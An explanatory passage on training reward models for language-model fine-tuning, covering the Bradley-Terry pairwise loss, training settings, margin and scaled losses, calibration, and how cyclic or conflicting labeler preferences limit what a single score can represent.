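Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each one by its final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counted as correct. They kept the unembedding matrix and continued to train the network to predict text. Their scoring head had two parameters, which scaled and shifted the raw score of one special token. A network trained to predict correctness at every token learned more slowly than one trained to predict it only at the end, but it performed better in the end because the other soon overfitted. These results come from problems with checkable answers and may not carry over to preferences.

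### Which model to start from, and how large

The main text of the InstructGPT paper describes a reward model that started from the SFT model. The appendix specifies that the final one started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on nine public language datasets, including question answering and reading comprehension. This choice was "mostly for historical reasons", and Ouyang and colleagues report similar results when starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model, but give no figures. The choice of starting checkpoint probably matters less than the quality of the underlying network, at least among versions of the same model.

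OpenAI used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but their training was less stable, so they were a poor starting point for the value function. They would also have taken a lot of compute, because PPO uses a value function as well as a reward model, and OpenAI would have had to run two networks of that size. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies. Using the same reward model for every policy also made it easier to compare policies of different sizes.

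A reward model can still be too small. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on the same summary comparisons. Accuracy on held-out human choices was 62.8% at 1 billion parameters, 66.9% at 2.8 billion and 68.9% at 6.9 billion. The two larger models matched GPT-3.5's choice of the better summary 73% and 77% of the time, but the smallest matched it only about 40% of the time. The smallest model therefore usually gave the higher score to the summary GPT-3.5 judged worse, which its above-chance accuracy on human choices did not reveal.

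Open reward models have mostly stayed near InstructGPT's size or shrunk. In Skywork's September 2024 list of results on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, a 27-billion-parameter model ranked first with 93.8, an 8-billion one third with 92.5, and a 340-billion one fourth with 92.2. In January 2025, models with 27 billion parameters held second, third and fifth place, according to *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). Later that year, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on Liu and colleagues' filtered data outperformed much larger ones. In 2026, *CRISP* trained models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and *Poolwise* included several of 7 or 8 billion.

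These are research models, and the companies with the strongest chatbots may use larger ones. A recent model of about 8 billion parameters is a sensible first choice for a developer starting now. If the cost of scoring matters, a smaller model is worth trying, provided the developer compares it with the larger one on their own prompts.

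## The pairwise loss and the training run

A new value head has random weights, so the reward model's first scores don't reflect quality. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is larger the more the scores disagree with the labelers' choices.

### From a labeler's choice to a loss

In the Bradley-Terry model, every item has a positive strength, and the probability that it beats another item is its share of their combined strength. If one completion has strength 3 and another has strength 1, people should pick the stronger one 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the time. A network's output can be negative, so the score stands for the logarithm of the strength. Write *r*_c for the chosen completion's score and *r*_r for the rejected one's. The model's probability for the labeler's choice is then

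*p* = exp(*r*_c) / (exp(*r*_c) + exp(*r*_r)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ = *r*_c − *r*_r.

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*r*_c) gives the second form, which is the logistic function of the score gap Δ, usually written σ(Δ). The gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds, so odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap of log 3, or about 1.1.

Good scores give a high probability to the choices that people actually made. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset (its likelihood) is the product of the pairs' probabilities. That product is far too small for a computer to store, since 100,000 pairs at 70% each come to about 10 to the power of −15,490. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns something to maximise into something to minimise. Each pair then contributes

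loss = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ)).

The formula requires a winner, so it cannot represent a tie, a limitation that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists. Comparisons from one ranking are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities overstates the evidence they provide. Real preferences also may not follow the Bradley-Terry model at all.

### How strongly each pair moves the scores

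The gradient of the loss is the rate at which the loss changes as a score changes. Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the gradient. The derivative of σ(Δ) is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), so the gradient on the chosen score is

−σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) / σ(Δ) = −(1 − *p*) = −1 + *p*.

The gradient of the loss is 1 − *p* for the rejected score and −(1 − *p*) for the chosen score, where 1 − *p* is the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. Each pair therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down by equal amounts.

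| Score gap | Probability of the observed choice | Loss | Gradient on the chosen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | −0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | −0.047 |

Widening the gap between the preferred response's reward and the rejected response's reward always lowers the loss, but by less as the gap grows. The gradient with respect to the gap shrinks without reaching zero, and at a gap of 10 its magnitude is about 0.00005.

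*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this weighting as implicit hard-example mining, because training concentrates on the pairs the model hasn't yet learned. A pair in the wrong order gets a larger weight than a pair with equal scores, and the weight approaches 1 as the error grows. The guide's claim that gradients are largest for pairs with similar scores therefore isn't quite right.

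Suppose the model correctly scores one completion 3 points above another, but the labeler clicked the wrong one. The labeled winner's score minus the loser's is then −3, so the loss gradient with respect to that difference has magnitude 0.953, about twenty times what it would be with the right label. As the model improves, a larger share of its remaining large gradients comes from wrong or unusual labels.

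The gradients on the scores then change the head's weights in proportion to the push times the difference between the two hidden states. For the two career answers scored earlier, at 1.3 and −0.4, the hidden states differ by (0.8, −1.0, 1.5, 0) and the push is 0.154, so the four weights move in proportion to (0.12, −0.15, 0.23, 0). The fourth weight doesn't change because the two hidden states have the same fourth value. The chosen answer pushes the bias up and the rejected one pushes it down by the same amount, so the pairwise loss never trains it. The gradients also continue into the backbone.

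### One ranked prompt

Another of Ouyang and colleagues' sample prompts requests a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. Suppose a labeler ranks four such stories A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and a partly trained reward model scores them 1.2, 0.5, 0.7 and −0.4. The ranking contains six pairs:

| Pair (winner first) | Score gap | Probability | Loss | Push (1 − *p*) |
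|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.7 | 0.668 | 0.403 | 0.332 |
| A, C | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| A, D | 1.6 | 0.832 | 0.184 | 0.168 |
| B, C | −0.2 | 0.450 | 0.798 | 0.550 |
| B, D | 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.341 | 0.289 |
| C, D | 1.1 | 0.750 | 0.287 | 0.250 |

The model orders five of the six pairs correctly, and the mean loss is about 0.415. The one mistake, B against C, accounts for about a third of the total loss.

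Story B appears in three pairs. Its wins over C and D push its score up by 0.550 + 0.289, and its loss to A pushes it down by 0.332. The net push is 0.507 upward, or 0.085 after dividing by the six pairs. The same calculation gives 0.146 upward for A, 0.113 downward for C and 0.118 downward for D.

If the scores moved by exactly those amounts, B would rise to 0.585 and C would fall to 0.587, which almost corrects the mistake in one step. Real scores don't move this independently, because the same weights produce all four. A change that raises B may also raise C if the stories are similar.

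### Why a prompt's comparisons belong together

The simplest way to train on rankings is to split them into pairs and shuffle all the pairs into one dataset. When Ouyang and colleagues did this, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, learning details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones.

A single pass over the pairs was enough to cause overfitting because the pairs overlap. In a ranking of *K* completions, each completion appears in *K* − 1 pairs. A completion from a nine-way ranking can therefore contribute to eight separate updates in one pass, and with that repetition the model can memorise whether that particular text tends to win or lose.

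Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch, the group of examples that the program processes before each update. Each completion then contributes to a single update, which combines the pushes from all its pairs, as in the calculation for story B. They report much better accuracy and loss on held-out comparisons but don't give figures.

Grouping also saves computation. A completion's score doesn't depend on what it is up against, so nine forward passes are enough for all 36 pairs in a nine-way ranking. Scoring the pairs separately would take 72 passes, at two per pair. (The InstructGPT paper counts 36, one per pair.)

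Its loss formula includes a factor that needs some explanation. With *K*(*K* − 1)/2 as the number of pairs in a ranking, it reads

loss = −[1 / (*K*(*K* − 1)/2)] · E[log σ(*r*_c − *r*_r)],

where E stands for the average over comparisons in the dataset. Taken literally, this averages over pairs twice. The sensible reading is that the program adds up the losses for a prompt's pairs, divides by the number of pairs, and then averages over prompts. This gives every prompt the same weight. Without the division, a nine-way ranking would count six times as much as a four-way one. The formula leaves open whether the divisor includes the ties that OpenAI dropped. If it does, prompts with many ties count for less.

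Cui and colleagues handled overlapping pairs differently when they trained UltraRM, the reward model based on UltraFeedback. They mixed in comparisons from other public datasets, and for two of these they sampled at most five pairs from each post so that the model wouldn't overfit particular prompts. Limiting the pairs is easier to add to an existing training program, but it discards comparisons. If a dataset has only one pair per prompt, neither method is needed and the averaging factor is 1.

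### The settings of the run

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model for one epoch, or one pass through the training data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started at 9 × 10⁻⁶ and fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. Each batch held 64 prompts with up to nine completions each, which gave at most 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. The training set had 33,207 prompts, so the run took about 519 updates.

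Later projects used similar settings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) trained much larger reward models on a small, carefully filtered NVIDIA dataset.

| | InstructGPT | UltraRM | HelpSteer2-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
| Training data | 33,207 ranked prompts | 749,702 pairs | 6,766 pairs |
| Epochs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
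| Batch size | 64 prompts | 512 pairs | 128 pairs |
| Highest learning rate | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Updates (approximate) | 519 | 1,464 | 53 |

The number of epochs matters more than the exact learning rate. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they changed the learning rate by up to 50%, but training for more than one epoch quickly worsened the loss on held-out data. Wang and colleagues also found that training past the first epoch drastically raised held-out loss and lowered RewardBench scores. According to Lambert, training for one epoch is the most common practice. Collecting more comparisons is generally a better first step towards improving the model than adding epochs. The number of comparisons also affects how much a policy can gain before overoptimisation begins.

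Further training can be worthwhile even after the held-out loss starts to rise. OpenAI trained the SFT model for 16 epochs, although its held-out loss started to worsen after the first, because people's ratings of its answers kept improving. The reward model, however, is meant to predict choices on new prompts, and its held-out loss measures that directly.

### Shifting and stretching the scores

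Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the predicted choices nor the training. If the four bear stories scored 11.2, 10.5, 10.7 and 9.6, all six gaps between them would stay the same, and so would every loss and push. The pushes on the four stories add up to zero, so the loss favours neither a higher nor a lower average score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons and under the model's assumptions, the learned scores converge to the true reward up to an additive constant.

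The constant can differ between prompts, because labelers only compare completions of the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer about careers and subtracting 5 from the score of every bear story would leave the loss unchanged. A shared network makes such extreme offsets unlikely, but the loss doesn't prevent them. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to about 2.7, and an answer with a score of −15 was as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one. Such a score is only meaningful when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

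OpenAI shifted the reward model's scores so that the demonstrations averaged 0. A positive score therefore means that the reward model rates an answer above the average demonstration. A known zero point is also useful when a program relies on absolute scores, such as a fixed score for unfinished answers. Because the shift is the same for every prompt, it can't remove offsets that differ between prompts.

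Developers can instead keep the scores centred during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists this as one remedy and describes subtracting a running mean. Developers can also add a small penalty to each pair's loss, such as 0.01 × (*r*_c + *r*_r)². This penalty is 0.79 for scores of 5.3 and 3.6 but zero for scores of 0.85 and −0.85, although the gap is 1.7 in both cases. It pushes both scores in the same direction by the same amount, so it doesn't directly affect which one is higher. It also acts on each prompt separately, unlike a single shift applied to all scores.

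Centring alone is unlikely to make a reward model more accurate, because it adds no information about what people prefer. It helps by keeping scores in a convenient range for later steps. But it can mislead a developer comparing prompts, because it pulls the average score towards 0 for both a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones.

Unlike shifting the scores, multiplying them changes the loss. Doubling all four bear-story scores keeps the same order and the same mistake, but lowers the mean loss from 0.415 to 0.291, because wider score gaps reduce the loss on the five correctly ordered pairs. Multiplying the original scores by ten gives 0.356, as the growing loss on the one misordered pair starts to outweigh those reductions. Mistakes and disagreements in the training data keep the scores from growing too large.

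Once a model orders every training pair correctly, the loss no longer limits the size of its scores, because scaling them up always lowers it. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that two related losses have no finite optimum in this situation unless the developer adds a penalty on size. This unlimited growth also helps explain why overfitting shows up so clearly in the held-out loss. A model that has memorised its training pairs can keep scaling up its scores, which increases the loss on every new pair it orders wrongly. A held-out pair in the wrong order has a loss of 1.3 at a gap of −1 and about 10 at a gap of −10. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so it can stay almost flat while the loss gets much worse.

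Very large gaps are also hard to estimate from data. A 99% preference corresponds to a gap of 4.6 and a 99.9% preference to a gap of 6.9, and telling the two apart takes a great many labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* therefore recommends comparing completions that are fairly close in quality.

### A sign error to watch for

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, print the loss as log(1 + exp(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected)), which reverses the sign of the gap. With this formula, a chosen completion that scores 3 points above the rejected one has a loss of 3.049, and one that scores 3 points below has a loss of 0.049. This is evidently a misprint, since the text describes a loss that separates the two completions, and the sample code in Lambert's later book has the right sign.

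Training on the printed formula would produce a reward model that scores rejected completions above the ones labelers preferred. A policy trained on those scores would learn to write the kind of answer labelers rejected.

Reversing the sign of the score difference in the loss has the same effect as swapping the chosen and rejected columns in the data. In both cases the loss falls just as it would in a correct run, but a model that should have picked the preferred completion 70% of the time will pick it about 30% of the time. Before training, a developer can check the code for a reversed sign by confirming that the loss function returns 0.049 for a chosen score of 3 and a rejected score of 0.

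### Using the strength of a preference

The plain loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" as the same label. When Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2, its 2023 family of chat models, it used the labelers' grades by subtracting a margin *m* from the score gap:

loss = −log σ(Δ − *m*).

In one version, *m* was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A pair with a margin of 3 and a gap of 3 has the same loss and gradient as a pair with no margin and a gap of 0, so training keeps widening the gap well after the order is right. A gap of 3 also no longer means a 95% chance of being chosen, because the margin changes the simple relationship between scores and probabilities.

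Margins raised average accuracy only slightly on Meta's helpfulness comparisons, from 62.5% without a margin to 62.9% with the margins above and 63.0% with margins a third as large. The larger margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but slightly lowered it on nearly tied pairs. They also pushed the scores towards two clusters, which may make reinforcement learning less stable. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

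UltraRM also used the margin, with GPT-4's ratings in place of human grades. Cui and colleagues set it to the difference between the two completions' ratings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and to 0 for datasets that had only rankings. They rescaled because their datasets used different rating scales, which could make training unstable. UltraRM did well on human preferences, but this doesn't show how much the margin contributed.

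Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference instead:

loss = −*m* · log σ(Δ).

This is equivalent to including a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. Their calculations for a "much better" pair, with *m* = 3, show the difference:

| Score gap | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.049 | 6.003 | 9.146 |
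| −1 | 1.313 | 4.018 | 3.940 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 2.127 | 0.940 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.693 | 0.146 |

The scaled loss penalizes serious mistakes more heavily and shrinks sooner once the order is right. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model trained with it scored 92.7 on RewardBench, while those trained with the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5. They suggest that the margin loss can pull a model away from correct predictions, since it gives a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 1 a loss above 2. However, the gradient on that pair still widens its gap, so any harm has to come through the effect on other pairs. They also suggest, more convincingly, that the scaled loss helps by giving less weight to slight preferences, where labelers make more errors than on strong ones.

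The weights are a matter of judgement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a version, adapted from the INF-ORM reward model, with weights of 1, 3 and 10. A "much better" pair counts as much as ten "slightly better" ones. The paper calls these weights margins although they multiply the loss, so a developer copying a recipe should check the formula as well as the name.

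Developers can also use soft labels, assigning each grade a target probability, such as 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the target, so training stops widening the reward gap once it reaches 2.94 for the 95% target or 0.62 for the 65% target.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that all these methods require the developer to invent the numbers. Their method learns them by dividing the range of possible score gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and fitting the boundaries together with the reward model. They compared it with margins, scaling and soft labels on two datasets, three starting models and two benchmarks. The best version of their method had the highest average in 7 of the 12 comparisons. Of the other five, scaling won two, and margins, soft labels and another version of their method won one each.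 Scaling beat margins in 7 of the 12, so the clear advantage it had in Wang and colleagues' experiments does not always hold.

Those benchmark tables omit the plain loss, which appears only in a separate error analysis. On RewardBench, a model trained with the plain loss made 433 mistakes, with an average score gap of 3.8, and one trained with learned boundaries made 282, with an average gap of 0.5. Afsharrad and colleagues take the smaller gap as evidence of much less severe errors, but they compare raw scores. Their method penalizes large boundaries, so its scores may just cover a smaller range. All their models also trained for eight epochs, long enough for the plain loss to widen the range of scores. A comparison with a plain-loss model stopped after one epoch would be more informative.

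### Rating answers instead of comparing them

A reward model can learn from ratings instead of comparisons. People rate each answer separately, and the model learns by regression to predict the rating, with the squared difference between prediction and rating as the loss. The architecture can stay the same.

Comparing training on ratings with training on preferences fairly is difficult, because most datasets have only one kind of label, and converting ratings to preferences loses information. Two answers can both deserve a 3 even though one is better. Wang and colleagues therefore collected both kinds of label for the same prompts and answers. Labelers rated each answer and then chose between the two, with ties not allowed. They still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

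The regression model, trained on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, scored 93.0 on RewardBench. The preference-trained models started either from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general chat model, or from that regression model:

| Loss | Starting from the chat model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best preference model trained from the chat model scored 92.7, about the same as regression at 93.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two approaches matters less than using all the information in the labels, including preference strength.

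Combining regression and preference training did better than either alone. ExPO, which extends the weight changes between the regression model and the scaled model by a factor of 1.52, raised the score further to 94.1. Reversing the order, so that regression training started from a preference model, reached only 92.2. That model's initial predictions could be as low as −35, far outside the 0 to 4 range, so the early losses were very large. When Wang and colleagues replaced the separate preference labels with preferences derived from the ratings, the combined method scored 92.9, no better than regression alone.

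*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for the combination to work. Reducing the squared error of individual scores also lowers an upper limit on how often the model orders pairs incorrectly. For example, if every score is within 0.5 of the true one, the gap between two scores can be off by at most 1, so the model correctly orders any pair whose true gap is larger than 1. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can order every pair correctly while all its scores are off by 30.

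The differences in the table are small, so they warrant caution. RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs, so a simple accuracy near 93% has a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues also chose among checkpoints and learning rates by their RewardBench scores, which somewhat inflates all the results. After submission, they learned that 42 of their prompts shared some wording with the benchmark's, and removing them lowered the 93.7 score to 93.3. The near-tie between regression and preference training is credible, but the exact ranking of the variants may not carry over to another dataset.

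The choice may depend more on how a developer will use the scores. Regression scores stay close to the rating scale, so a developer can filter training data by an absolute threshold, such as keeping only answers scored above 3. Scores from preference training only support relative choices, such as keeping the best of ten answers to the same prompt. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, preference training took 8 hours on an eight-GPU machine, while regression took 24.

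The plain loss is the sensible default for a dataset with only chosen and rejected labels. If labelers also recorded preference strengths or ratings, the scaled loss and regression training are both easy enough to try and to test against the plain loss on held-out comparisons that were not used to choose the settings.

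## What a single score can and cannot represent

The reward model gives each answer one number, whichever loss the developer picks. The meaning of that number depends on how people choose between answers, and their choices can depart from the Bradley-Terry model in several ways.

### What the numbers mean if the model holds

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a labeler prefers one to the other, given the same prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* gives assumptions under which this is exactly true. Each answer has a fixed underlying value, but each labeler sees it through a personal bias and picks whichever answer looks better. The difference between a labeler's biases on the two answers follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution.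 Under these assumptions, the 85% for the career answers (scores of 1.3 and −0.4) is the share of labelers who prefer the higher-scoring answer. The same formula also fits labelers who have identical preferences but choose inconsistently, each picking that answer 85% of the time. The data can't distinguish these two cases if each pair has only one label.

The gap between two answers' scores measures how reliably people choose one over the other, not how much better it is. Suppose 95% of labelers prefer a correctly spelled answer to one with a typo, and 95% prefer a safe drug dose to a dangerous one. Both gaps are about 2.9, although the typo is trivial and the dangerous dose could kill someone.

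Scores for different prompts can't be compared, because adding the same amount to every score for one prompt doesn't change the loss. An answer about taxes that scores 2 may be worse than a poem that scores 1.

Applying the logistic function to a score of 1.3 gives 0.79, the predicted probability that people will prefer that answer to one that scores 0 on the same prompt. This is not the probability that the answer is correct, because the answer people like better gets the higher score even if both are wrong.

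A prediction that never comes true can win as many comparisons as one that comes true half the time, even when the judge is perfectly honest. Suppose a ball lands on the left half the time and on the right half the time, never in the middle. A judge compares two predictions and picks the one nearer to where the ball landed. "Middle" beats "left" whenever the ball lands on the right, so it wins half of those comparisons. "Right" also splits its comparisons evenly with both "middle" and "left", so all three predictions get equal scores. Converting those scores into probabilities gives the middle a probability of one third, although the ball never lands there.

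*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a simulation of a robot pushing a cube. The experiment started with a small language model that already predicted the probabilities of 12 outcomes accurately, then trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss, using each predicted probability as the outcome's strength. After training on an honest judge's comparisons, the model put 33 to 43 percentage points of probability on outcomes that never occurred under the simulated conditions. More comparisons didn't fix this. A different loss, which accounted for the judge's rule, kept the figure below 1.4 points on the same comparisons. The experiment tested the loss rather than a reward model, so it applies to reward scores only as a warning against reading them as probabilities of truth.

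### Checking the probabilities against real choices

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what happens. Among pairs where it gives one answer an 80% chance of being preferred, people should choose that answer 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bins by probability, takes the gap between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

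Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured how well calibrated reward models are on RewardBench 2, a test with four candidate answers per question. They converted the four scores into probabilities of being the best answer by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all four exponentials. The bear stories from the previous section, with scores of 1.2, 0.5, 0.7 and −0.4, would get 43%, 22%, 26% and 9%. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. The link between calibration and accuracy was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in the last two because a small slip can ruin an answer.

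Their test compares probabilities with the benchmark's answer key, but a reward model learns from people's choices. If only 70% of people recognise the right answer to a type of question, a model that predicts 70% is perfectly calibrated to people but 30 points too low against the key. To find out whether the scores predict labelers' choices, a developer should measure calibration on held-out human comparisons.

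Overconfidence is a common fault and is easy to correct. Suppose a model predicts 90% on pairs where people agree with it only 75% of the time. Those percentages correspond to odds of 9 to 1 and 3 to 1, or score gaps of 2.2 and 1.1, so halving every score corrects the overconfidence without changing any ranking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends using 50 to 200 labelled examples to fit such a divisor when a scoring model moves to a new domain. A single divisor can't correct a model that is overconfident about mathematics and underconfident about poetry.

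### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose labelers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. A 70% preference needs a score gap of 0.85, so no three scores can represent all three preferences. A would have to score 0.85 above B, B 0.85 above C, and C 0.85 above A.

Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time, with equally many comparisons per pair. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. A beats B 20 points more often than predicted, which pushes A's score up, and beats C 20 points less often than predicted, which pushes it down by the same amount. The pushes on B and C cancel in the same way. The loss has a single minimum, apart from shifts that affect all scores equally, so no other scores fit better. The average loss is 0.693, the same as for guessing, while a model free to predict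 70% for each pair would reach 0.611. Someone who sees only the scores would conclude that people find the three answers equally good.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every labeler is consistent. If a third of labelers rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact test for whether any set of scores can reproduce the choices. For any loop of compared answers, the test adds up the log-odds of the preferences, reversing the sign where the loop runs against the recorded direction. Scores that fit perfectly exist if and only if every loop adds up to zero. The circle above adds up to 2.54. Less obviously, preferences can fail the test even when the order is clear. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all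 at 70%, the loop adds up to 0.85. For scores to fit, A would have to beat C 84% of the time.

Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two language models. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models remained. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds, against an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone, so the circular part is probably real, but it is tiny. The best single scores lost 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 after allowing for noise, compared with 0.119 bits for the 70% circle. One score per model is thus nearly sufficient for ranking models on this site. Pooling votes across many prompts and people can create circles or average them away, so answers to a single prompt may behave differently.

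A network can represent circular preferences if it scores pairs of answers instead of single answers. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a pair score that changes sign when the two answers swap places, and these scores don't have to sum to zero around a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) compared this kind of model with Bradley-Terry reward models on circular preferences built from UltraFeedback, and reports that the pair-scoring model captured them. Because those cycles were constructed deliberately, the test doesn't show how often cycles occur in ordinary preference data.

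### Labelers who want different things

Suppose half the labelers want a short answer to the career question and half want a detailed one. Each answer wins half the comparisons, so the score gap is zero, as it would be for two answers nobody could tell apart. If 60% of labelers want the short answer, the gap is 0.41, which looks like a mild general preference even if every labeler feels strongly. A policy trained on the score will write shorter answers for everyone.

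Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the choice but isn't in the reward model's input. Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. If 80% of users have high incomes and would rather read about something else, the answer that mentions the grant scores 1.39 lower than the alternative.

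Suppose mentioning the grant makes the response 1 unit less useful to each high-income student and 10 units more useful to each low-income student. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant if the aim is to maximize the average benefit. If low-income students gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4 and the chatbot should leave it out. The comparisons are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, with hidden context, no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, however many there are.

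Training on ratings would recover the average if people used the rating scale the same way. But a few people with extreme preferences can outweigh everyone else in an average, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

When there are more than two answers and labelers compare all pairs equally often, the pooled scores rank the answers by average win rate, as does a voting rule called the Borda count. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate matches the real one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted rate.

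This rule can put an answer first even though most labelers prefer another. Suppose 48% of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, 12% rank them A, C, B, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, so its average win rate is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 88% against C, so its average is 64% and it gets the highest score. That is a defensible compromise, since 40% of labelers put A last and only 12% put B last. But if the developer removes C from the dataset, A scores higher than B. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers labelers saw. Labelers who understand the rule also have a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by ranking a strong rival last.

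Disagreement does less harm when it resembles random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the variation around each answer's average value is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the scores rank the answers by average value. The Pell Grant example violates the requirement of identical distributions because opinions vary far more about one answer than about the other.

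Developers can create hidden context themselves by merging datasets. In Anthropic's public preference data, some labelers chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together. They then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Training labels | Scored the harmful answer higher | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
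|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model still preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, because an answer that complies is usually more "helpful" than a refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer, and the range is wide where the labels conflict. Ranking answers by the low end of that range reduced one such model's preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%. Its helpfulness accuracy stayed at 66.2%, two points below the ordinary combined model's. If a dataset records which instruction each labeler followed, training two separate reward models is simpler.

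### Differences that labelers overlook

Labelers may agree about what they want and still fail to see which answer comes closer to it. A false claim in a fluent answer can take ten minutes to check, while a garbled sentence is obvious at a glance. Xing models the log-odds of the labeler's choice as the true difference between the two answers multiplied by an attention factor, which is low when the difference is hard to see.

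A near-even split can then mean that two answers are equally good or that labelers couldn't see which was better. The choices alone don't reveal which, and uneven attention can even reverse the ranking. In Xing's example, careful judgement would value A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. With one choice of attention levels, the numbers are:

| Pair (better answer first) | True difference | Attention | Labelers who pick the better answer | Best-fitting scores predict |
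|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A, C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B, C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

Most labelers pick the better response in every pair, but the best-fitting scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B first even though A is better. C's fault is obvious next to B, so a large majority prefers B to C, and this raises B's score above A's.

The example assumes that a correct value exists for each answer, that labelers have no other bias, that they see all three pairs equally often, and that attention varies tenfold between pairs. Xing derives the reversal for choices close to 50-50, but it also holds for the stronger preferences in the table. The attention model is a simplification that Xing motivates with economic theory but doesn't formally derive. Nobody has measured how often such reversals occur in real preference data.

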